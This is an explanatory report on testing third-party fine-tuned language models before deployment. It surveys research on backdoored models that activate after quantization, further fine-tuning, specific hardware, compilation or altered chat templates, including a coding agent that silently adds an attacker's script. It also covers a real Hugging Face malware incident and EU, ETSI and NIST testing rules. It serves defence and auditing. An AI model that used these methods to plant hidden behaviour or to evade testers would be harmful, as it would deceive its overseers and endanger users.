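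Searching a model's internal activity for an unknown trigger has worked mainly in simple cases. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes finding backdoors planted in a model with 1.8 billion weights through a simple arithmetic task. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the bad behavior and wanted to find the subject that triggered it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

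Having the base model should also help here. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tune with its counterpart in the base model, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) builds a monitor from the differences between the two models' weights, without needing the training data. Both go beyond subtracting the weights by trying to establish what the changes do.

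A recent benchmark suggests that all these methods still need much improvement. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, covers several ways of planting backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it tests could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor itself.

### Why most flagged models may be clean

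A flag without a trigger is hard to interpret because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner detects 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. It will flag

- 95 of the 100 backdoored models, and
- 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models.

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 1.9 percent, have a backdoor. In general, if a share p of models have backdoors, the scanner detects a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of clean models, then the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

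p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

| Models with a backdoor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 16% |

The fourth row uses the rates that Zeng and colleagues report for edited neurons. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, so every value in the first column is a guess. But when backdoors are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than detecting the last few backdoored models.

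A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If two scanners each had the rates in the first row and their errors were independent, about 27 percent of the models that both flagged would have a backdoor. In practice, something harmless, such as unusually heavy fine-tuning, might cause both scanners to flag the same clean model.

The best second test is to try the candidate trigger. In a sandbox with fake credentials, staff can send the volunteer's model 20 coding requests with the candidate and 20 without it, then do the same with the base model. If only the volunteer's model leaks the credentials, and only when the candidate is present, the company has seen the leak directly and no longer needs to worry about the scanner's false-alarm rate. The model is unsafe even if the trigger is a natural trojan.

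If none of the candidates works, the right response depends on the consequences of a mistake. A hub that deleted every flagged model would remove 4,995 clean models along with 95 backdoored ones. The billing company needs only one model, so it loses little by switching to a similar fine-tune that passes the same scan, if one is available.

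## Can a model pass its tests and then behave differently in use?

A fine-tune that passes every test so far, including the search for triggers, has passed with only one combination of weights, chat template, number format, software and hardware. The billing company may change any of these before customers use the assistant. For example, it might test the full-size model on a rented machine and then run a compressed copy in its own office.

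Such changes can cause accidental faults, as Kimi K2's template did. But someone can also prepare a model so that a routine change triggers a backdoor. The tester sees nothing wrong, because the bad behavior starts only after the change.

### Safe at full size, harmful when compressed

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, so many full-size models that may behave differently share the same compressed copy. For example, if a format kept only one decimal place, weights of 0.23 and 0.18 would both become 0.2. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that an attacker can use this to publish a full-size language model that appears harmless but becomes harmful when a user compresses it with a widely used method.

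The 2024 attack worked on models compressed by simple rounding. Many people instead use GGUF, a file format with compression methods that adjust the rounding to reduce errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked nine of these methods on three models. They report that the compressed and full-size versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in how often they wrote insecure code, and by 85.0 points in how often they inserted content the attacker had chosen.

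The person who makes the compressed copy can be honest. In the scenario that Egashira and colleagues describe, a helpful member of the community converts the model and uploads the result without knowing what the conversion activates. Compressing the model itself wouldn't protect the billing company if the volunteer had prepared the model this way. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes this kind of victim, a user with limited computing power who downloads a full-size model and compresses it.

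Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, made models that could turn harmful after any of 13 common changes. These were five kinds of 4-bit compression, five kinds of pruning (deleting weights to make a model smaller) and three kinds of merging. They altered some models to stop refusing harmful requests and others to insert the name "McDonald" into ordinary answers:

| Version tested | Harmful requests not refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests not refused, Qwen3 4B | Answers with the name, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers with the name, Qwen3 4B |
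|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered, full size | 6% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Altered, NF4 | 76% | 71% | 97% | 98% |
| Altered, FP4 | 96% | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| Altered, GPTQ | 45% | 93% | 17% | 96% |
| Altered, AWQ | 53% | 31% | 86% | 96% |
| Altered, GGUF Q4_K_M | 11% | 45% | 92% | 10% |

A tester who compared the first two rows would find little to worry about. Q4_K_M barely affected refusals in models that no one had tampered with, but that does not show how a tampered model will behave in the same format. The planted behavior appeared at least 20 percent of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations of four models, three planted behaviors and the 13 changes.

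A compressed model's behavior also depends on the sample text that GPTQ uses to choose its rounding. When Zhan and colleagues compressed the altered Llama with one common sample, the name appeared in fewer than a fifth of its answers, but with three other samples it appeared in 82 to 95 percent. Two files with the same "GPTQ 4-bit" label can therefore behave very differently, so a pass for one doesn't show that the other would pass.

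In another experiment, compression activated a backdoor that also needed a trigger phrase. With the phrase, the full-size Llama never switched to Chinese, and the full-size Qwen did so in 3 percent of answers. After NF4 compression, the rates rose to 95 percent for Llama and 73 percent for Qwen. Even a tester who knew the exact phrase would probably have cleared the full-size models, so the company should also run its trigger searches on the compressed copy.

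These alterations reduced performance somewhat. Before compression, the Llama model that later lost its refusals kept an average of 91 percent of the original model's benchmark scores. A careful buyer would notice the loss but could easily attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Behavior that the buyer's own training activates

The billing company may want to train the assistant further on its own support messages. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered models so that harmless training of this kind activated a planted behavior. The attacker didn't need to know which examples the buyer would use.

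One test used Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers trained an ordinary copy and an altered copy on each of four public datasets, then measured how often each complied with harmful requests:

| Further training | Ordinary copy complied | Altered copy complied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

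Before the extra training, the altered copy looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. Harmless training also weakened the ordinary copy's refusals, so a company that saw refusals drop sharply might blame its own data. To check, it could train a trusted copy of the same base model on the same examples and compare the two, though this requires a second training run.

A single trial training run would not show how a model behaves after training on other data. Gloaguen and colleagues altered another small model, Phi-2, to insert an advertisement into its answers. It did so in 65.3 percent of answers after further training on maths, but in only 0.6 percent after further training on general instructions.

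Before any further training, the altered Llama scored 56.4 percent on the GSM8K maths problems, against 68.5 percent for the original. A company would discover this weakness by trying to reproduce the published score. The experiments covered only small models, so the method might work better or worse on one with 30 billion weights.

If someone had planted such a behavior in the base model, the volunteer could have activated it by accident. A buyer who trains a suspect model further to remove such a behavior could also activate it. In a preliminary experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning sometimes activated the behavior they had planted instead of removing it.

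### Identical weights on different machines

Rounding differences between machines usually change little more than a model's wording, but *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, uses them to create a backdoor.

CertiK's researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent with permission to run commands. When the model ran on a Mac, Calculator opened. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics card for data centers, Codex replied politely and no program opened. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and the model contained no check of the device's name.

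The machines differed in how they handled extremely small numbers. When CertiK doubled 4,096 values of ±2⁻¹³⁰ (about ±7 × 10⁻⁴⁰), the A100 gave the right answer every time and the Mac always gave zero. Someone can train a model to amplify this kind of discrepancy so that it determines whether the model outputs a polite reply or a command.

Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) showed in *FloatDoor* that the hardware alone can be enough. They altered a Qwen3 model so that, given identical prompts, it was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the targeted machine. Its scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same on every platform. An auditor could therefore test the model thoroughly on a different machine and correctly report that its code was no worse than usual there.

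The condition can also be a software setting, such as compilation, which rearranges a model's calculations to make it run faster. Developers often leave compilation off while they test and turn it on for customers. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) altered four models with up to 3 billion weights so that they gave the attacker's answers only when compiled. The attacks succeeded 90 percent of the time on average across four tasks, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. One version of the attack affected inputs chosen in advance, and the other needed a trigger that had no effect until someone compiled the model.

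Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, did something similar with image classifiers on five NVIDIA graphics cards. They picked an image and altered the model until it classified that image differently on two of the cards. This worked more than 94 percent of the time for almost every pair of cards, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their performance. It failed, as expected, for one model on two cards whose arithmetic was identical. The attack became less reliable as the researchers added more images, so it suits an attacker with one specific target better than one who wants widespread damage.

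### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Changing the chat template is much easier than methods that require training. An altered template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the technique in July 2025.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well a backdoor in the chat template works on 18 models. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or an altered template, with or without a trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 90 percent with the original template and no phrase. Adding only the phrase, or only the altered template, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 15 percent.

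The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One model answered "a doctor" when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become. The correct answer was a priest, but a reviewer who didn't know that would have had no reason to doubt the model's answer.

Many of the usual checks can't find this backdoor. The weights are unchanged, so comparing them with the base model's weights shows no difference. Changing the inference engine doesn't help either, because each engine runs the template in the file. When the researchers tried three of the models on four engines, the backdoor's success rate varied by less than 5 percent on average. A filter on customers' messages also misses the backdoor, because it checks only what the customers typed.

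Fogel and colleagues also tested a coding agent. When a developer used an ordinary phrase to ask the agent to get an app ready for release, it added an attacker's script and didn't mention it in its explanation. The researchers inspected every file from five runs without the phrase and found nothing unusual. *BadTemplate* (2026), a related study, tested six open and three closed models and found that hidden template instructions were more effective than earlier backdoors placed in prompts.

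Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, but these templates contained only text and ordinary logic.

Unlike weights, though, a template is human-readable. The researchers recommend extracting it from the download and comparing it line by line with the one the original maker published. Their backdoor added fewer than ten lines. They consider the comparison impractical on a large scale because many organizations change templates for good reasons, and those changes would set off false alarms. The billing company has only one file to check, so reading a few extra lines should take minutes. Pillar Security warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one, so staff must take the template from the downloaded file.

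If nobody can explain the extra lines, the company can replace the template with the official one. It then has to repeat its tests, since the volunteer may have trained the model with a different layout.

### A template changed after upload

Attackers have already used altered templates outside the laboratory. Düzgün scanned 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories on November 26, 2026, and reports that the five malicious models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The number of people affected could be much lower, because people can download a file several times or never run it.

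Three of the models came from one account. Whenever the latest message contained "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Almost any test with factual questions would contain those words, but a test in a plain chat window gives the model no tool for carrying out the instruction. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the scan, nobody knows what the script did because Düzgün couldn't obtain a copy.

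The other two models belonged to a campaign called Mir2k, after the account that uploaded them. Each GGUF file had a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer attached after the last of the weights, where inference engines don't read. KIberblick gives the dates:

| Date | What happened | What a behavioral test would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| November 22 and 24 | The account uploaded the models with clean templates | Normal answers |
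| November 26 | The account replaced both templates | Answers that begin with a command for the user to run |

Anyone who ran that command would have unpacked and started the hidden program. Loading the model wasn't enough.

If the billing company had downloaded one of these models on November 25, no number of prompts would have exposed the campaign, because the template was clean and the engine ignored the extra data. If its live system had then fetched the latest version, the assistant would have started sending the command to customers.

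Pinning the version, as Oxford advises, would have prevented this. A GGUF file includes its template, so replacing the template changes the file's hash. But the pinned file would still have contained the spying program. To find it, staff would have had to compare the file's actual length with the point where the weights should end. Düzgün has published a tool, gguf-radar, that does this without running the model. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool and suggests reading its code before using it.

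The safetensors format doesn't allow such attachments, because its loader rejects any file with unexplained data. But the model's template is usually in a separate file, so a hash of the weights alone wouldn't detect a change to the template.

The company also can't count on the hub to catch the problem. KIberblick notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, and a 4-bit copy of the volunteer's model is about 15 GB. By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads.

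### What to test, and when to test again

The company should test the exact files it will use, with the same template, engine, settings and type of hardware that will serve customers. It should test again whenever any of these changes. Comparing file hashes will detect a changed file but not a new graphics card, engine version or compilation setting, so staff need to record those separately.

Testing the right version can matter far more than testing with many prompts. The altered Llama inserted the attacker's word in 92 percent of answers after Q4_K_M compression. If each answer is independent, the chance that three in a row lack the word is

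0.08³ ≈ 0.05 percent.

At full size, the word appeared in only about 1 percent of answers, which a reviewer could easily dismiss.

Machine time is a small part of the cost. The tests planned so far need about 9,200 answers from the candidate:

- 3,000 to support messages
- 2,400 to coding tasks
- 2,000 to red-team attempts
- 1,200 to questions about facts
- 600 to harmful and harmless requests in the refusal test

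If the company's graphics card produced 1,000 answers an hour, the test would finish in a little over nine hours. Reading the suspicious answers takes longer. If that took two working days, a full retest every month would use 24 days of staff time a year. Installing routine updates together every three months would reduce that to eight. An urgent security fix shouldn't wait, but it still requires a retest.

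A company that runs the model on two types of graphics card has to test on both, though it may eventually be able to avoid some of this testing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that software can reproduce a model's output exactly without identical hardware, if enough is known about the original run. This has been shown for several NVIDIA cards, so it wouldn't yet help a tester who needed to reproduce the result from CertiK's Mac.

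Customers of a hosted service can't follow the rule fully, but they can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, and they can repeat a short test on a schedule. A fault could still last until the next test.

Even a test of the final system can miss a backdoor that needs a second condition, such as a phrase, a topic or a date. The compressed Llama that switched to Chinese still answered every ordinary prompt in English. Möller and colleagues' classifiers would pass a test even on the card the attacker had chosen, unless the test included the one image the attack was built around.

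## What do regulators and standards bodies expect?

Companies still largely decide for themselves how much of this testing to do, because most official documents on testing an outside model are voluntary. The strictest binding rules, the European Union's for high-risk AI systems, won't apply until December 2027. Under several of the documents, companies should test a model before using it and guard against tampering, but they choose the number of prompts and the passing score themselves.

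### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a system's provider, which is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and sells or runs it under its own name. A company that only uses the system in its work is a deployer. The Act's testing duties for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person should get credit.

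Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. An acceptance test also uses metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the Act gives no numbers for them. For example, a provider might set a threshold that a credit tool reveals another applicant's data in fewer than 1 percent of requests. By the 3/n rule, it would then need about 300 independent tests without a leak.

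Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, the provider must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to "model poisoning", which means tampering with a system's pre-trained components, for example by putting a backdoor in the volunteer's fine-tune.

Providers must write down their test procedures, including how often they run them, and keep the technical documentation for ten years. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system has become dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't require deployers to repeat the provider's tests.

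The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all of this:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay happened because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. The Commission had proposed linking the dates to the arrival of those standards, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

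Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that launches a credit tool in November 2027 could avoid the testing duties for years. Replacing the model inside the tool could end the exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change. According to CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines in June 2026 on the related question of when a modification is "substantial".

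### What a supplier owes the company that builds on its model

Article 25 of the Act divides duties among the companies that contribute to a high-risk system. The provider and whoever supplies its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. People who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

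The volunteer's fine-tune can answer questions and write code, so it is probably still a general-purpose model. If the billing company's assistant were high-risk, the company would then need a written agreement with the volunteer, whom it knows only by a username. The July 2026 regulation also added breaches of this duty to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower amount.

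Support questions and programming help aren't on the high-risk list, so none of this applies to the assistant as planned. But if a customer started using it to decide which private individuals may pay in installments, that could amount to assessing their credit. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose like this becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The billing company would then have to give the customer its documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use would probably be enough.

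### When a fine-tuner becomes a model's provider

The Act has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models, and a company that modifies such a model may become its provider. This happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission uses computing power as an indicator. Under that indicator, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

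A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Suppose the base model's maker trained its 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the volunteer trained them further on 150 million:

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Volunteer's fine-tuning | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁸) | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |

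The volunteer used 0.001 percent of the original compute and would have needed about 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. If the original compute is unknown, the Commission's guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which for a model of this size is a third of 10²³ operations. That threshold would still be about 1,200 times the compute the volunteer used. The billing company would be just as far below it if it fine-tuned the model on its own support messages.

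The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The article advises companies to consider carefully whether their changes are significant, because the guidelines call for case-by-case judgment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more reassuring and ties the duties to the one-third mark.

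Compute is a poor indicator of how much a model's behavior has changed, although it is easy to measure and the high threshold spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork. ProjectDiscovery planted its backdoor for less than $50, and merging models involves no further training. The people most likely to damage a model's safety behavior will therefore almost never become its provider under this test.

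Becoming a provider wouldn't require much more behavioral testing. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a modifier's duties cover only the modification. For most models, those duties concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Only models with systemic risk need adversarial testing. Cooley points out that makers of open-source models are also exempt from some of the documentation they would otherwise give to companies that build on their work. The billing company may therefore get little information from the base model's maker, even if that maker follows the law.

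### The European security standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, comes much closer to describing an acceptance test. The standard, EN 304 223, covers all AI systems that organizations deploy, whether or not the AI Act treats them as high-risk. Standards bodies in Europe had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it as a national standard. It remains voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

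The ETSI standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The UK code, from January 2025, is also voluntary and has similar testing provisions.

ETSI calls a company that puts a model into its own systems a system operator. Anyone who creates or adapts a model is a developer, including an individual such as the volunteer. In ETSI's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A system operator that follows the standard

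- assesses the security risks of any outside component
- reruns evaluations on a released model that it intends to use
- tests the complete system before deployment, preferably with independent security testers
- tells users before it updates the model
- checks its logs for unexpected behavior.

Rerunning published evaluations exposes a wrong template or a missing setting, but ETSI doesn't say which evaluations to repeat or how closely the results should match the published ones. Developers have to publish hashes of the model's components, and ETSI recommends that they treat a major update like a new model and repeat the security tests.

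In one example from a separate ETSI guide (2025), a company that builds a chatbot might read the published documentation and benchmarks of the model it uses "or conduct independent tests". This is laxer than the standard itself, which requires operators to rerun evaluations. For a fraud-detection system, the guide suggests keeping approved models in an internal store and using only those in production. Like pinning a version, this keeps later changes to the files out of the product.

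### American guidance and procurement rules

In the United States, the main guidance comes from the standards agency NIST and is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organizations to test a system under conditions similar to those they will use it in, and to keep monitoring any pre-trained models they build on. A 2024 supplement for generative AI adds red-teaming, including for attacks that poison training data.

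NIST's most directly relevant guidance on third-party models is SP 800-218A (2024), which extends its advice on secure software to AI. NIST recommends that organizations verify an acquired model's integrity and provenance, then test it thoroughly for vulnerabilities and malicious content before using it. NIST doesn't explain how to test for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

In 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31 on AI 800-2, a draft about how to run and report tests. The draft focuses on measuring what models can do. Researchers at Princeton replied that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and urged NIST to make reliability one of the main things to test. Their criticism is well founded for buyers, because a compressed model can keep its average score while many of its individual answers change.

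NIST also published AI 800-3, statistical advice written partly for organizations that buy AI. It recommends a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In many cases, this measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the usual methods do. NIST illustrates this with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method helps a buyer judge whether one candidate really beats another, but it doesn't determine what score is good enough.

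Public test questions can also leak into training data, so NIST has started a program that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will initially focus on models that handle images as well as text, so it may not help the billing company for some time.

Federal agencies have firmer instructions. In April 2025, the White House budget office told them in memorandum M-25-21 to test AI before using it in decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency without access to the model's code or weights must test it another way, such as by sending prompts and observing the answers. The memorandum binds agencies, so it affects a vendor only through the contract. If the billing company sold its software to an agency, it could expect requests for test results even if the software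 wasn't used for such decisions.

### Banks and their vendors' models

Bank supervisors have long experience with outside models, such as credit scores. In their 2011 guidance, they expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product even if the vendor kept its workings secret. A bank could do this by changing the inputs to see how the results responded, or by comparing the results with another model's, both of which are now called black-box tests.

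On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version still discusses vendor products, but RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, states that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

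More importantly for language models, the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC, which regulates national banks, explains in the bulletin introducing the revision, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is a fair reason not to prescribe detailed tests. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks now have to work out many of the problems themselves, especially with agents. A bank can still apply the old principle and validate its own use of a vendor's assistant, and would be wise to.

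### Guidance from elsewhere

In April 2024, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They recommend inspecting an imported model in an isolated environment and scanning it for malicious code before using it. They also advise a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security when an organization moves to a new version of a model.

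Singapore's government has drafted a voluntary starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It covers invented facts, undesirable content, leaked data and adversarial prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also hosts a document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, on best practices for running evaluations. It excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so testers who followed it would still have to decide what counts as a passing score.

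ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. Independent auditors can certify that a company has procedures for testing systems and choosing suppliers, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. A company could follow its own procedures, deploy a third-party model with a backdoor, and still be certified.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security flaws, discusses backdoors more openly than most. In its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, it includes tampered models and poisoned data, and warns that backdoors are hard to test for. It also publishes a guide to testing AI systems, where buyers can find ideas for attacks to try.

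### The texts compared

| Text and legal force | Comparison with a baseline | Security testing | Backdoor testing | Records | Retesting after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law, from December 2027) | Thresholds set beforehand; no comparison with a base model | Required, in proportion to the risk | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate"; no test named | Documentation for 10 years, logs for at least 6 months | Provider sets the frequency; new assessment after a substantial modification |
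| ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | Rerun evaluations on released models | Before deployment, preferably by independent testers | None named | Audit trail, hashes, reasons for using a poorly documented model | Recommended after major updates |
| NIST framework and its supplements (voluntary) | Test under conditions like those in use | Red-teaming | Test acquired models for malicious content; no method given | Document the tests and results | Regular monitoring |
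| Memorandum M-25-21 (binds US agencies) | None named | Testing before use; no particular attacks named | None named | Written impact assessment | Ongoing monitoring |
| US bank guidance (supervisory, not enforceable) | Generative AI not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Joint cybersecurity advice (voluntary) | None named | Inspect and test in isolation | Scan for malicious code | Version control and logs | Full evaluation of each new version |
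| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, certifiable) | Criteria that the company chooses | Depends on the company's risk assessment | None named | Needed for certification | Depends on the company's procedures |
| OWASP guides (voluntary) | None required | Red-teaming | Covers poisoning, with a warning that tests may miss it | List of components | Ongoing monitoring |

The expectations in the backdoor column are the weakest. A scan for malicious code would find the program attached to the Mir2k files but not a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code. None of these texts requires a buyer to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, although the comparison takes few resources and shows which requests the fine-tuned model no longer refuses.

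### Requirements that tests can't satisfy

Some of the wording calls for more than testing can deliver. Under EN 304 223, developers and system operators "shall ensure" that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI's guide goes further for systems connected to other software, advising that the risk assessment should cover "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". Testing can't achieve this because even the possible three-token triggers are too numerous to try.

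ETSI partly answers this objection in the standard itself. It acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organization applies, and that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It asks developers to record where public training data came from. Keeping these records is a realistic aim and much more useful than promising that the data is clean, because developers can then check whether a model was trained on a web page that is later reported as poisoned.

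The AI Act leaves similar room for judgment. Providers must have ways to detect model poisoning, but only "where appropriate", and Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or information. The remaining risk must be one they judge acceptable. A provider could therefore comply without proving that its model has no backdoor, which is sensible because no known test can prove that. But a careless provider could use the same wording to justify doing almost nothing, at least until the Commission's guidelines and the technical standards are ready.

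NIST's supplement on generative AI also warns that current testing before deployment may be inadequate or poorly matched to real use. TrojAI's final report is more direct about the limits of searching for hidden triggers. For now, to meet these expectations honestly, a company should describe which searches it ran and what they could have missed. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly advise listing a missing signature as an open risk.

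### What the billing company should do

If the billing company sells in the EU, the law already requires it to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. The company doesn't have to run the AI Act's high-risk tests, and fine-tuning the model wouldn't make the company its provider. Data protection and consumer rights laws still apply, and customers' contracts may require more.

The company could reasonably follow EN 304 223 anyway, and the tests already planned cover most of it. The main addition would be paperwork. The company should keep the model files and their hashes, the chat template, the settings, the prompts, the answers, and the passing scores with the date it set them. The 9,200 answers would take up only 18 megabytes, at about 2 kilobytes each. The full-size model takes up 60 gigabytes, but nobody could repeat the tests after an incident without it.

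The volunteer's vague page would be the hardest part. Under the standard, an operator that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier exists. It also has to assess the risk, add safeguards and share this documentation with its users. The billing company would have trouble justifying its choice because it could use a well-documented model. It would also have to tell its customers that an anonymous volunteer made the model that reads their invoices.
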